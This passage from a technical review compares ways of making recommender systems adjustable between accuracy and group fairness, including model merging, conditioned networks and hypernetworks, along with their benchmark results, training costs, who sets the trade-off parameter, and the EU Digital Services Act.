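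θ = θ_base + λ₁ · τ₁ + λ₂ · τ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are merging coefficients, not the fairness weight of earlier sections. Plain interpolation, which Jia and colleagues call Soup, uses the preference weights themselves as the coefficients.

Jia and colleagues doubt that plain interpolation suits sequential recommenders, which predict the next choice from the order of earlier ones. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. In a recommender called TiSASRec, the top two directions explained 25.7% and 15.8% of the variation between task vectors, or 41.5% together. They conclude that the specialists don't share the simple linear structure that makes merging work in other models.

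This is weak evidence by itself. The linear structure they mean is that a model's output changes in proportion to small changes in its weights, which can be true however widely the task vectors scatter. The behaviour of merged models is a more direct test. Shen and colleagues found that plain interpolation stayed close to retraining when one objective had nearly all the weight, but differed substantially from it at settings in between.

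RecSoup makes two changes to plain interpolation. It first prunes each task vector by resetting its less important entries to zero. Each entry's score is the average of its share of the vector's total squared size and the absolute value of its product with the other specialist's change to the same weight. RecSoup keeps entries in descending order of score until they account for 90–95% of the total squared size. The example below prunes the accuracy specialist's vector at a 90% threshold, using invented changes to four weights.

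| Weight | Accuracy specialist's change | Fairness specialist's change | Share of squared size | Product with the other change | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | No |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes |

Pruning leaves weight 2 entirely to the fairness specialist, which relies on it. It keeps weight 3, although the specialists change it in opposite directions, because taking the absolute value makes opposite changes count the same as matching ones. Jia and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a weight that both objectives depend on may matter precisely because the objectives conflict over it. On MovieLens-1M, adding the product to the score raised hypervolume by 1.8% to 5.0% compared with a pruning method that uses only the size of each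 change.

RecSoup then learns the merging coefficients. A small network takes the preference weights and outputs λ₁ and λ₂, and training adjusts only this network, using a small part of the data. Jia and colleagues describe the learned coefficients as non-linear, but their implementation notes specify a single linear layer. Unless something non-linear follows that layer, the coefficients change at a constant rate as the preferences change, and the merged models still lie on a straight line, as in plain interpolation, but with different endpoints.

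In the test of accuracy against the gender gap, the learned coefficients didn't help without pruning. Hypervolume was 0.397 with plain interpolation, 0.387 with learned coefficients alone, and 0.427 with learned coefficients and pruning.

### When the best path bends

Choosing weights along a straight line works only if the best weights for each setting lie close to that line. Toure, Auger and colleagues worked out when this holds for two bowl-shaped losses in *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018). The weights where neither loss can be reduced without raising the other always form a continuous curve between the lowest points of the two bowls. The curve is straight if the bowls have the same shape, even if one is steeper overall, but in general it bends. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) gives the same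 condition for any number of objectives.

The bend can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, with these losses:

accuracy loss = x² + 10y²

fairness loss = 10(1 − x)² + (1 − y)²

The accuracy specialist is at (0, 0) and the fairness specialist at (1, 1). Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 2.75 on both objectives. The point (0.91, 0.09) dominates it, with a loss of 0.91 on both. Accuracy is most sensitive to y and fairness to x, so the best compromise keeps y close to the accuracy specialist's value and x close to the fairness specialist's.

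Learning how far to move along the line can't fix this, because the better model isn't on it. YODO can move both ends of its line during training, which helps, but the line must stay straight. A hypernetwork can output weights along a curve. RecSoup's two coefficients could also reach models off the line between the specialists, but a linear layer limits them to another straight line.

### Does merging have a theoretical advantage?

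Jia and colleagues use a theorem to argue that merging can reach models that a generator can't. They assume that the optimal models form the straight line between two specialists, θ₁ and θ₂, which are a distance L₀ apart. A generator g turns a setting between 0 and 1 into weights, and L limits how fast its output can change, so moving the setting by 0.1 moves the weights by at most 0.1 · L. According to the theorem, if L is below L₀, the generator can't produce every model on the line.

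The assumption about the optimal set is doubtful. Jia and colleagues call it common in model merging and cite Rame and colleagues, who present it as a working hypothesis for networks fine-tuned from a good pre-trained model. The assumption also conflicts with RecSoup's motivation. If the straight line between the specialists were optimal, plain interpolation would already reach every optimal model, and pruning and learned coefficients would be unnecessary. Pruning also moves RecSoup off that line, because adding a pruned task vector to the base model no longer gives back the original specialist.

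Separately, the proof assumes that the generator reaches both specialists, with g(1) = θ₁ and g(0) = θ₂, which contradicts the theorem's requirement that L be below L₀. Under that assumption, moving the setting from 0 to 1 changes the weights by L₀, so L must be at least L₀.

Without that assumption, the theorem is trivially true. If the specialists are 10 apart and the generator's weights can move by at most 8 over the whole range of settings, it can't reach both. But a generator need not be this limited, since training can make its output change faster. Plain interpolation is a simple generator, g(s) = s · θ₁ + (1 − s) · θ₂ for a setting s. Its L is exactly L₀, and it produces every model on the line.

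## Does one adjustable model match separate models, and what does it save?

The experiments on Cofair and MoFIR did not include the same model retrained for each setting. The RecSoup benchmark does, but for diversity rather than fairness. For each dataset and backbone, Jia and colleagues trained separate models at settings that shifted weight from accuracy to diversity, the variety of categories on a list. They compared these with a re-ranker (MMR), a hypernetwork (CMR), a diffusion model (Paragon) and their own merging method, using MovieLens-1M and Amazon's grocery and toy reviews. The table gives hypervolumes.

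| Dataset and backbone | Retrained | RecSoup | CMR | Paragon | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, SASRec | 0.660 | 0.709 | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0.115 |
| MovieLens-1M, GRU4Rec | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.446 | 0.414 | 0.108 |
| MovieLens-1M, TiSASRec | 0.676 | 0.690 | 0.530 | 0.523 | 0.119 |
| Grocery, SASRec | 0.736 | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.601 | 0.532 |
| Grocery, GRU4Rec | 0.700 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.370 | 0.465 |
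| Grocery, TiSASRec | 0.639 | 0.484 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 0.512 |
| Toys, SASRec | 0.612 | 0.576 | 0.382 | 0.248 | 0.576 |
| Toys, GRU4Rec | 0.607 | 0.432 | 0.358 | 0.052 | 0.543 |
| Toys, TiSASRec | 0.608 | 0.615 | 0.432 | 0.235 | 0.597 |

Retraining has the largest hypervolume in six of the nine rows. RecSoup roughly matches it on MovieLens-1M, ranging from 1% below to 7% above. On the grocery data, RecSoup reaches only 83%, 47% and 76% of the retrained hypervolume. It does worst there with GRU4Rec, where MMR also beats it.

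MMR does surprisingly well on the Amazon data, where its hypervolume averages 0.538 over the six rows, against 0.508 for RecSoup, 0.271 for Paragon and 0.234 for CMR. But it offers fewer choices. On groceries, MMR produced three to five undominated points per backbone, while RecSoup produced nine to eleven. On MovieLens-1M, MMR produced only two.

MMR's definition of diversity may be one reason it failed on MovieLens-1M. MMR favours items whose categories overlap little with those of items already chosen, while the other methods trained on a smooth version of α-NDCG, which gives less credit each time a category repeats. The limits of re-ranking described earlier don't explain the failure. Each test ranks a hidden item against 99 random ones, and MMR re-ranked 100 candidates, so it seems to have re-ranked the whole test list.

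Jia and colleagues treat retraining as the best achievable result, yet RecSoup beats it in three rows. They suggest that merging finds good models that retraining misses, which is possible because a retrained model may not reach the best result for its setting. The differences could also be due to chance. The table gives one number per cell and no spread between runs, and RecSoup without pruning scored even higher with SASRec on MovieLens-1M (0.723).

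### A second benchmark with a different winner

Shen and colleagues had already compared Paragon with retraining on the same three backbones, and Paragon did better in eight of nine combinations of dataset and backbone. In the RecSoup benchmark, Paragon did worse than retraining in all nine.

Part of the difference comes from the measure. Shen and colleagues compute a hypervolume for each setting separately and average the results, which doesn't reward variety across settings. For models A, B and C from the second section, the separate rectangles have areas of 0.010, 0.014 and 0.021, which average 0.015. The broken control that returns C at every setting averages 0.021, so it scores higher than the working one.

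The choice of measure can't fully explain why the results differ. With GRU4Rec on Amazon groceries, Shen and colleagues measured an average hypervolume of 0.362 for CMR and 0.156 for retraining. CMR's accuracy and diversity also correlated with those of the retrained models, at 0.83 and 0.91. In the RecSoup benchmark, the same method on the same backbone and product category produced a single undominated point, and results moved in the requested direction for only 2 of 55 pairs of settings. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause, since Xiao Zhang co-wrote the CMR, Paragon and RecSoup papers. Unstable training, which Jia and colleagues name as a weakness of weight generators, seems more likely. An operator who trains a hypernetwork once would not know which result to expect.

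### The fairness test has no retrained models

For accuracy against the NDCG gap between men and women, Jia and colleagues report one dataset and one backbone, MovieLens-1M with SASRec.

| Method | Hypervolume | Controllability score | Undominated points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecSoup | 0.427 | 0.673 | 5 |
| Plain interpolation | 0.397 | 0.691 | 6 |
| CMR | 0.264 | 0.836 | 4 |

RecSoup's controllability score is the lowest of the three but well above chance. If accuracy and fairness each moved at random, both would move the right way in about a quarter of pairs.

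Without results for retrained models, the cause of the disorder is unclear. Separately trained models might score no better on a gap this small, since retraining scored as low as 0.849 even on accuracy and diversity, where the measures are steadier. If retrained models scored 0.95 on the gender gap, the disorder would come from merging, but if they scored 0.7, it would come from the measure.

A further test added diversity as a third objective, again without retrained models. RecSoup had a higher hypervolume than plain interpolation (0.615 against 0.602), but interpolation controlled the accuracy-fairness pair slightly better (0.882 against 0.864).

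The direct evidence on fairness comes from classifiers. In glaucoma detection, conditioned models came within 0.03 of the hypervolume of nine separate models. Recommenders differ enough from yes-or-no classifiers that this result is only a rough guide.

### Shared capacity and where the setting enters

The most obvious reason for a shortfall is that one set of weights has to work for every setting. Loss-conditional training assumes that the network is large enough to reproduce every separate model, an assumption that Taufiq and colleagues concede is hard to verify in practice.

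Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, present MOSEL, a conditioned model that applies FiLM at one layer partway through the network. They prove, for a simplified account of early training, that drawing random preferences favours features useful to both objectives and suppresses those useful to only one. This suggests that a limited network may lose features that serve a single objective. The strength of the effect depends on how the preferences are drawn.

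Celik and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it probably is for objectives that mostly agree. Their model, trained to recognise two overlapping pictures at once, did better than models trained to recognise only one of them. Accuracy and fairness are a harder case. If training suppresses features that track gender, which help only accuracy, the adjustable model will do worse than a dedicated model at settings that favour accuracy.

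However, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that one language model, given the preference in its prompt, had a frontier comparable to that of separate models for each preference. This result may not apply to recommenders, because language models have much more spare capacity than most recommenders of the kind in these experiments, which are tiny.

How the setting enters the network can matter more than how many weights the network has. COSMOS, an older single-model method, takes the preferences as extra input features. COSMOS and MOSEL were both tested on predicting gender from the face photographs in FairFace, with equal true-positive rates across racial groups. On the training losses, COSMOS reached 19% of the largest possible hypervolume and MOSEL reached 99%. Of 25 settings, COSMOS had about three undominated on average and MOSEL had about fourteen. In a separate test on CelebA,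 MOSEL added 672 weights to a network of 17.5 million and COSMOS added 1,072, so size doesn't explain MOSEL's lead.

Celik and colleagues also took an ordinary classifier and gave each group its own decision threshold after training, which is the classifier's counterpart of re-ranking. This simple method did better than MOSEL on COMPAS, with a test hypervolume of 0.645 against 0.568, but much worse on Adult, with 0.618 against 0.849.

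### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

Two losses conflict when a step that lowers one raises the other. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is negative when the losses conflict. For the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1) from the section on separate models, the cosine is −0.71.

*Cardinality-Decomposed Loss* (2026) measured conflict between two losses in a recommender, the BPR loss and a loss for predicting attributes from the embeddings. In every setting tested, the two conflicted on their shared weights from the first training step. An adversarial fairness loss hides an attribute instead of predicting it, so its gradient at the embeddings points in the opposite direction. The finding therefore shows that a ranking loss can compete with a second loss for the same embeddings, but not that accuracy must compete with fairness. Zhang and colleagues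 expected such conflicts between the three losses of CPFR and trained it with a method designed to manage them.

Separate models face this conflict too, but a conditioned model also faces a conflict between settings. Suppose one training step draws λ = 0 and the next draws λ = 3, with the same two gradients. The first step follows only the accuracy gradient, (2, 0), and lowers the first weight. The second follows (2, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (−1, 3) and raises it. A model trained only at λ = 3 would never take the first step. The conditioning layers have to learn to separate the two settings, and until they do, the shared weights are a compromise between them.

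### Weak ends and thin data

The settings at either end of the range have neighbours on only one side, so a network that responds smoothly to its setting tends to pull them towards the middle. Wilm, Normann and Stepprath (2024) tested one end in *Pareto Front Approximation for Multi-Objective Session-Based Recommender Systems*. They built MultiTRON, a single recommender for the German online shop OTTO that takes as input the balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They set it to clicks only and compared it with one of their earlier models, which had the same architecture and was trained on clicks alone.

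| Dataset | Clicks in training data | Recall@20, dedicated model | Recall@20, MultiTRON at clicks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diginetica | 0.9 million | 0.541 | 0.529 |
| Yoochoose | 31.6 million | 0.732 | 0.724 |
| OTTO | 194.7 million | 0.472 | 0.485 |

At the click end, the adjustable model does slightly worse than a dedicated model on two datasets, by 2.2% and 1.1%, and 2.8% better on the largest. Two design choices probably help. Wilm and colleagues draw the preferences so that about 41% of draws give one objective more than 90% of the weight, compared with 20% for uniform draws. They also add a penalty that keeps the frontier from collapsing to a narrow range. They did not compare the order end with a dedicated model.

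MultiTRON's deficit shrinks as the data grow, and the RecSoup benchmark shows a similar pattern. MovieLens-1M has about a million ratings from 6,034 users, while the Amazon grocery set, as Shen and colleagues prepared it, has 53,258 interactions from 4,905 users. Summed over the three backbones, RecSoup's hypervolume is 103% of the retrained models' hypervolume on MovieLens-1M and 69% on groceries. Jia and colleagues also attribute the collapse of the weight generators on Amazon to sparse data.

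It is less clear why sparse data should hurt an adjustable model more than separate models, since both train on the same records. One possibility is that a generator or merger builds on specialist models that have each fitted some noise, and combining them adds their errors together. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the number of categories (156 for Amazon's groceries and 18 for the films), which changes what diversity means. Gradually removing records from one dataset would separate these explanations, but none of these studies did this.

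### Training time

Chen and colleagues report the seconds per epoch (one pass through the data) and the number of epochs for Cofair and its four rivals. Multiplying the two gives total training time. The table compares Cofair with whichever rival was fastest.

| Backbone and dataset | Cofair | Fastest rival | Five times the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR, MovieLens-1M | 4.79 s × 7.44 epochs = 36 s | FairRec, 135 s | 673 s |
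| BPR, Lastfm-360K | 12.24 s × 26.04 epochs = 319 s | ComFair, 680 s | 3,399 s |
| LightGCN, MovieLens-1M | 7.55 s × 11.04 epochs = 83 s | AFRL, 141 s | 706 s |
| LightGCN, Lastfm-360K | 27.79 s × 35.58 epochs = 989 s | AFRL, 623 s | 3,116 s |

In the last row, Cofair takes 59% longer than AFRL if AFRL's 55 epochs cover all five fairness levels. If they cover only one level, AFRL needs 3,116 seconds for all five, and Cofair takes about a third as long. The paper by Chen and colleagues supports both readings, because its text describes the epochs as those required to produce five levels, but its table labels them as the average number of best epochs, which normally refers to a single run.

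I would not favor either reading on the numbers alone. On MovieLens-1M, AFRL with LightGCN trained for 8 epochs per level under the first reading and 40 under the second, and Cofair's 11 lies between the two. Under either reading, Cofair saves training time in three of the four cases, by a factor between 1.7 and 19.

Han and colleagues overstate how much training time YODO saves. They report that training for 100 levels on a set of census records about employment takes 3.53 seconds with YODO and 425 seconds with 100 fixed models. But in their own timings, one fixed model takes 3.53 seconds and YODO takes 4.25. The correct comparison is therefore 4.25 seconds against 353, a factor of 83 instead of 120. Across four datasets, YODO took 20% to 55% longer to train than a single fixed model, and its two sets of weights take twice the memory.

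Networks that only add a conditioning layer have almost no overhead. On CelebA, MOSEL took about four hours to train, the same as an ordinary network that weights its objectives equally. Wilm and colleagues report that MultiTRON trained as fast as a single-objective model and needed no more epochs.

### The time to change a setting

Some methods need time after training to build new weights for each setting. For one setting on MovieLens-1M, Jia and colleagues measured 0.045 milliseconds for RecSoup, 7.5 milliseconds for a hypernetwork and 88 seconds for a diffusion model with 10,000 denoising steps. Shen and colleagues report about 2.6 seconds for Paragon in their own tests, where retraining SASRec took 293 seconds on MovieLens-1M, 91 on Amazon groceries and 47 on data from an electronics shop.

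These delays occur once per change of setting, not once per recommendation. An operator who changes the balance once a week will not notice the difference between 0.045 and 7.5 milliseconds, but the difference matters if every user has a personal setting. Building weights for a million users one after another would take 45 seconds with RecSoup, about two hours with the hypernetwork, and nearly three years with the diffusion model, which takes 88 seconds per user. If there are only a few settings, the operator can build each version once and store it.

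RecSoup also takes longer to merge larger models. According to Jia and colleagues' analysis, the time needed to merge full models is proportional to the number of weights. A recommender's weights are mostly item embeddings, so merging takes longer when there are more items. The grocery set has 2,420 items, while OTTO's public dataset has 1.8 million.

Paragon's 2.6 seconds do not include the time to train the adapters it learns from. If training each adapter takes about as long as retraining for one setting, training n adapters takes about as long as retraining for n settings. Paragon can therefore save time only if an operator needs more than n settings.

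### Validating each setting

An operator who trains one adjustable model still needs to check each setting, because with a controllability score of 0.673, a higher fairness weight may not give fairer lists.

Offline, the extra checking needs little data. Hoeffding's bound from the second section puts a model's accuracy within 0.014 of the measured value for a test set of 10,000 people. For the bound to hold for m settings at once, the operator replaces ln 40 in the formula with ln(40m). Five settings need about 14,400 people for the same precision, and 100 settings need about 22,500. The same people can test every setting, whether the settings come from one adjustable model or from separate models.

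Live tests are more demanding because each visitor sees only one setting. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) used a single conditioned model to serve five groups of OTTO's customers for two weeks, with about 5.3 million impressions per group. They argue that training, deploying and maintaining several models side by side is often infeasible at that scale, so the single model made the experiment practical, though it was still large. A 1% rise in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% rise in clicks, which they could estimate closely. The effect of their order measure on purchases per click was much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 2.19, because purchases are rare.

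A live check on group fairness would need still more traffic. The gap between two equally large groups has twice the standard error of the overall average, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many visitors.

### The break-even point

Let T be the cost of training one separate model, S the cost of storing and serving it, and V the cost of validating one setting, all in the same units. Let an adjustable model cost a times as much to train as one separate model and b times as much to store. For N settings the two bills are

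separate models: N · (T + S + V)

adjustable model: a · T + b · S + N · V

Validation appears N times in both and cancels. The adjustable model is cheaper when

N > (a · T + b · S) / (T + S)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of a and b, so it always lies between them. The measured costs give these thresholds:

| Adjustable model | a (training) | b (storage) | Cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
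| MOSEL | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2nd setting |
| Loss-conditional classifier (Taufiq and colleagues) | 1.05 | about 1 | 2nd setting |
| YODO | 1.2 to 1.55 | 2 | 2nd setting |
| RecSoup, trained from scratch | about 3 | up to 3 | 4th setting |
| Cofair, if rivals' times cover one level | 0.3 to 1.6 | about 1.05 or less | 1st or 2nd setting |
| Cofair, if rivals' times cover five levels | 1.3 to 7.9 | about 1.05 or less | 2nd to 8th setting |

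The RecSoup row assumes that a base model and two specialists each need a full run. Jia and colleagues point out that companies often have such specialists already, in which case a is close to 0. The Cofair rows include only training time and compare Cofair with other methods, not with separate versions of itself. In the worst case, LightGCN on Lastfm-360K, Cofair would not start to save time until the eighth level, but it has only five levels.

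Storage hardly matters for small recommenders. A separate BPR model for MovieLens-1M has about 624,000 weights, or 2.5 megabytes, and Cofair's extra layers together add 5%. But a recommender with ten billion weights takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and eleven separate copies take 440 gigabytes.

Validating each setting adds the same time to both approaches, so it doesn't change the number of settings at which one adjustable model becomes faster, but it does reduce the percentage of time saved. At Taufiq and colleagues' training times, eleven separate models take about 1,100 minutes and one conditioned model takes 105, a saving of 90%. If validating each setting takes another 100 minutes, the totals are 2,200 and 1,205 minutes, and the saving falls to 45%.

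N should count every model an operator has to try, including those that never go into service. All seven runs in Ramirez and colleagues' search for one weight would count. With an adjustable model, the operator does the same search after training, so it can take less compute even if the operator will use only one setting.

Settings that nobody would choose should not count towards the savings, however. In the fairness test, five of RecSoup's eleven settings gave undominated points. Three training runs save 73% compared with training eleven separate models, but 40% compared with training five, if all five were undominated.

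## Who should set the parameter, and what does a setting promise?

An engineer who trains a separate model for each setting chooses the balance between accuracy and fairness before training. With an adjustable model, the platform, a regulator or the individual user can choose it after training by setting the trade-off parameter.

Even when the model is adjustable, the engineer keeps a good deal of influence by choosing, before training, which groups count, which measure of fairness to use and how wide a range the settings cover. Cofair's five levels depend on such choices. The platform can then choose a setting within that range. It sees everyone's lists, so it can measure how groups fare, but it also loses money if fairer lists attract fewer clicks. A regulator doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it depends on the platform for data. Users know best what they object to in their own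 recommendations, but each sees only their own list.

### A personal switch and a group gap

Suppose a job site has a fairness control with two levels (the numbers here are invented). At level 0, well-paid jobs make up 20% of the adverts women see and 40% of those men see. At level 1, they make up 45% for both groups. The site lets each user choose a level, and those who switch are typical of their group.

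| Who switches to level 1 | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Everybody | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Only women | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Only men | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If only men switch, the gap is wider than it would be with no control. If a share w of women and a share m of men switch, the gap between men's and women's rates is 0.20 + 0.05m − 0.25w, so the control widens the gap whenever men are more than five times as likely as women to switch. Women have more to gain from switching, but they may not know it, because users can't see the adverts a site didn't show them.

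Testing each level separately would not reveal a gap between groups that arises when users choose their own level. Suppose level 0 gave both men and women 0.30 and level 1 gave both 0.45. If 60% of men and 20% of women chose level 1, men would average 0.39 and women 0.33. Mixing two models worked in earlier sections because the platform assigned users at random, but when users choose for themselves, the groups can choose at different rates.

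A site could promise a maximum gap of 0.05 whatever its users chose only if men's rate at any level were within 0.05 of women's rate at every level. The control would then barely change how often anyone saw a well-paid job. The platform is therefore better placed than the user to set the parameter when the aim is to limit a gap between groups.

### Exposure adds up across users

Item-side fairness has a similar problem. Suppose long-tail items fill 10% of list slots at level 0 and 40% at level 1. If a tenth of users switch to level 1, and they use the service as much as everyone else, the long-tail share rises only to 13%. Half of all users would have to switch for it to reach 25%. Heavy users affect the share more, so if the tenth who switch see 30% of all slots, the share is 19%.

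Each switch at least moves exposure in the intended direction, which is not true of the job adverts. But users bear any loss of accuracy while sellers benefit, so few users may volunteer. The platform could make up the shortfall by adding more long-tail items to the lists of those who do. If 70% of slots stay at level 0 and the target is 25%, long-tail items have to fill 60% of the remaining slots, although the platform promised 40% at the level those users chose. A re-ranker that keeps running totals across users would make this correction automatically. The platform can therefore guarantee a total for sellers or a fixed level for each user, but not always both.

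### Choosing which attribute to hide

Users can more easily control a setting that affects only their own recommendations. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021), by the researchers who studied active and inactive shoppers, lets each user name the attributes, such as gender, age or occupation, that should not influence their list. Its standard is counterfactual fairness, which means that a user should be as likely to get the same recommendations if the attribute were different and everything that doesn't depend on it stayed the same. The standard applies to each user separately, so it doesn't depend on other users' choices.

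They remove the chosen attributes from the user's embedding with adversarial filters like Bose and Hamilton's. Their Separate Method trains one filter for every combination of attributes, which takes 7 filters for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. Their Combination Method trains one filter per attribute and averages the outputs of those the user selects. On MovieLens-1M, with the matrix factorisation model PMF, a new attacker's score for predicting gender fell from 0.770 to 0.539 with the Separate Method and 0.553 with the Combination Method, where 0.5 is chance.

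With another backbone, BiasedMF, the Combination Method was more accurate when it hid both gender and age (an NDCG@5 of 0.473) than when it hid gender alone (0.465). Hiding more attributes should normally reduce accuracy more. Averaging may explain this, since the age filter can put back some of the gender information that the gender filter removed.

AFRL, by Zhu and colleagues, builds up the embedding instead of stripping it down. It trains one encoder per attribute to keep only the information about that attribute, and another encoder to keep information about tastes that reveals none of the attributes. When a user asks the system to ignore gender, AFRL leaves out the gender encoding and merges the rest. Training draws a random combination of attributes for each user, so one model covers them all. These are its results on MovieLens-1M with SASRec when the user hides gender:

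| Method | Attacker's score for gender | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec alone | 0.755 | 0.571 |
| Separate Method | 0.637 | 0.481 |
| PFRec, which trains prompts for each combination | 0.518 | 0.478 |
| AFRL | 0.554 | 0.557 |

AFRL loses 2% of NDCG, while the other two methods lose about 16%. PFRec hides gender slightly better.

This control lets users choose which attribute to hide, but not how thoroughly. In both papers, the trade-off parameter λ is still set at training time. Li and colleagues searched values between 10 and 50 on the film data and between 100 and 1,000 on a set of insurance purchases. Zhu and colleagues traced their curves by training at six values from 0.001 to 100. Chen and colleagues cite this limit as a reason for building Cofair, where the strength is adjustable but the attribute is fixed.

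"Hide gender" is therefore a vague promise. With PMF on MovieLens-1M, the Separate Method lowered the attacker's score to 0.539 in tests by Li and colleagues, but only to 0.655 when Zhu and colleagues retested it. The two teams prepared the data differently and may have tuned the method differently, but a user who chose the same setting would have had much less protection in the second test.

Hiding an attribute completely may also go further than a user wants. A woman might object to seeing fewer well-paid jobs because of her gender, but still want a clothes shop to show her women's sizes. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) argues for removing only the unfair influence of an attribute, which requires designers to know in advance which influences are unfair. User feedback could help identify them, but it is very sparse, and many users would give none.

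### Stating a limit that people can check

A maximum gap is easier to understand than "level 3" or "λ = 0.5". The job site could promise that the rates at which men and women see well-paid jobs will differ by at most 0.05. The operator can find a level that meets the limit by measuring the gap at every level on held-out data.

Suppose five levels have measured gaps of 0.12, 0.08, 0.045, 0.02 and 0.01, each accurate to within 0.02. Level 3 seems to meet a limit of 0.05, but its true gap could be as high as 0.065. The operator should choose level 4, whose gap is at most 0.04. By Hoeffding's bound, measuring all five gaps this precisely takes about 30,000 people in each group.

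A limit on the gap alone can still allow very unequal treatment. If women see an advert at a rate of 0.01 and men at 0.05, the gap is within 0.05 although men see it five times as often. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, a study of job recommendation by researchers mostly at LinkedIn, rejected the plain gap partly for this reason. They use a measure called deviation from equal representation, which depends on each group's share of the total:

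D = 1 − k/(k − 1) · Σ (share_g − 1/k)²

where k is the number of groups. D is 1 when all groups do equally well. At level 0 of the job example, women's share is 1/3 and men's is 2/3, so D is 0.89. This handles different scales and more than two groups, but few people would guess from 0.89 that men see twice as many well-paid jobs as women. Hsu and colleagues found it hard to choose a threshold for D, so they improve it alongside average utility instead of setting a limit.

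A ratio would be easier to read in a public promise. A minimum rate for every group would also stop the site from closing the gap by showing men fewer well-paid jobs.

The promise also has to hold after launch, when users, items and tastes change. The operator should recompute the gap from the lists that people receive, at each level and for the mix of levels that users have chosen. It should also measure every level again whenever it retrains the backbone. These measurements require group labels for at least a sample of users.

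Live figures can mislead too. Hsu and colleagues note that people who get poor recommendations tend to leave. Suppose half the women on the job site see well-paid jobs at a rate of 0.10 and half at 0.30, for an average of 0.20. If the first half leave, the average for those who remain is 0.30. The gap with men halves, from 0.20 to 0.10, although nobody's adverts have changed. Tracking how many people in each group stop using the site would reveal this.

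### One model in a pipeline of several

Large recommenders use several models in sequence. In the design that Hsu and colleagues describe, a retrieval model first cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands. Separate scoring models then predict outcomes such as views, clicks and applications. The system adds up those predictions with fixed weights and recommends the items with the highest totals. A fairness level set on one scoring model therefore affects only part of each item's total.

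A system can be unfair even if each of its scoring models is fair. Suppose that, when judging job adverts, group A puts a weight of 0.8 on clicks and 0.2 on applications, group B has the opposite weights, and the scoring models are equally accurate for both groups.

| Job | Predicted click | Predicted application | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

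If A is the majority and the system uses A's weights, everyone gets job X. Group B gets a value of 0.26 when it could have had 0.46. Equal weights don't help, because X still scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4.

Hsu and colleagues prove an upper bound on this kind of gap for users who differ only in their group. Part of the bound shrinks as the scoring models improve. The rest depends on how far the system's weights are from each group's preferences, and no single set of weights can match two groups that want different things. A platform could use different weights for each demographic group, but companies commonly avoid this because it raises legal concerns about discrimination.

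Retrieval can cause a gap as well. Hsu and colleagues compare a group's users with the kinds of user found in both groups. If retrieval finds better items for one of these sets of users by more than some amount ε, their utilities differ by at least ε times the group's smallest preference weight, even if everything after retrieval is perfect. No fairness setting on a later model can remove this gap. With ε = 0.1 and a smallest weight of 0.2, it is at least 0.02.

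Their remedy is to adjust the final weights by trial and measure what users get from the whole system. They tested it on MovieLens, two sets of shopping data and one artificial dataset, starting from scoring models that were already fair to each group. On all four datasets, an automated search for both high utility and a high D gave significantly more equal results than random search or a search for utility alone. On the electronics data, its average utility was slightly lower than that of random search. The researchers simulated the differences in preferences between groups, so the tests don't show how large those differences are on a real platform. But with any fairness setting, the operator has to measure the gap in the final lists, since a level that works for one model may not work for the whole system.

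### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some control over recommenders. Article 27, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to state in their terms the main parameters of their recommenders, the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options for ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the interface where the content appears. Article 38, which Prighter's *Recommender systems* reproduces, requires each recommender on a very large platform (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to have at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

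Neither article mentions fairness between groups or requires a platform to offer a fairness control. If a platform let users choose a fairness level, the rule on switching would probably apply, because the level changes the order of items.

A feed without profiling is not necessarily fair to groups either. If all four film-watchers from the first section got the same list, *Alien* then *Brazil*, DP@2 would fall to its ideal value of 0. But Kim and Lou would both miss the film they wanted, and the NDCG gap would widen from 0.185 to 0.815.

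Article 34 is more relevant to group fairness. Very large platforms must assess every year whether their services harm fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and must consider the design of their recommenders. They must also reduce the risks they find, undergo independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators (EU Law Analysis, 2026). A measured maximum gap could be evidence in this assessment, but Article 34 doesn't specify a fairness measure or a limit. Article 26 bans advertising based on profiling that uses special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not gender. This resembles hiding an attribute, except that lawmakers choose the attributes for everyone.

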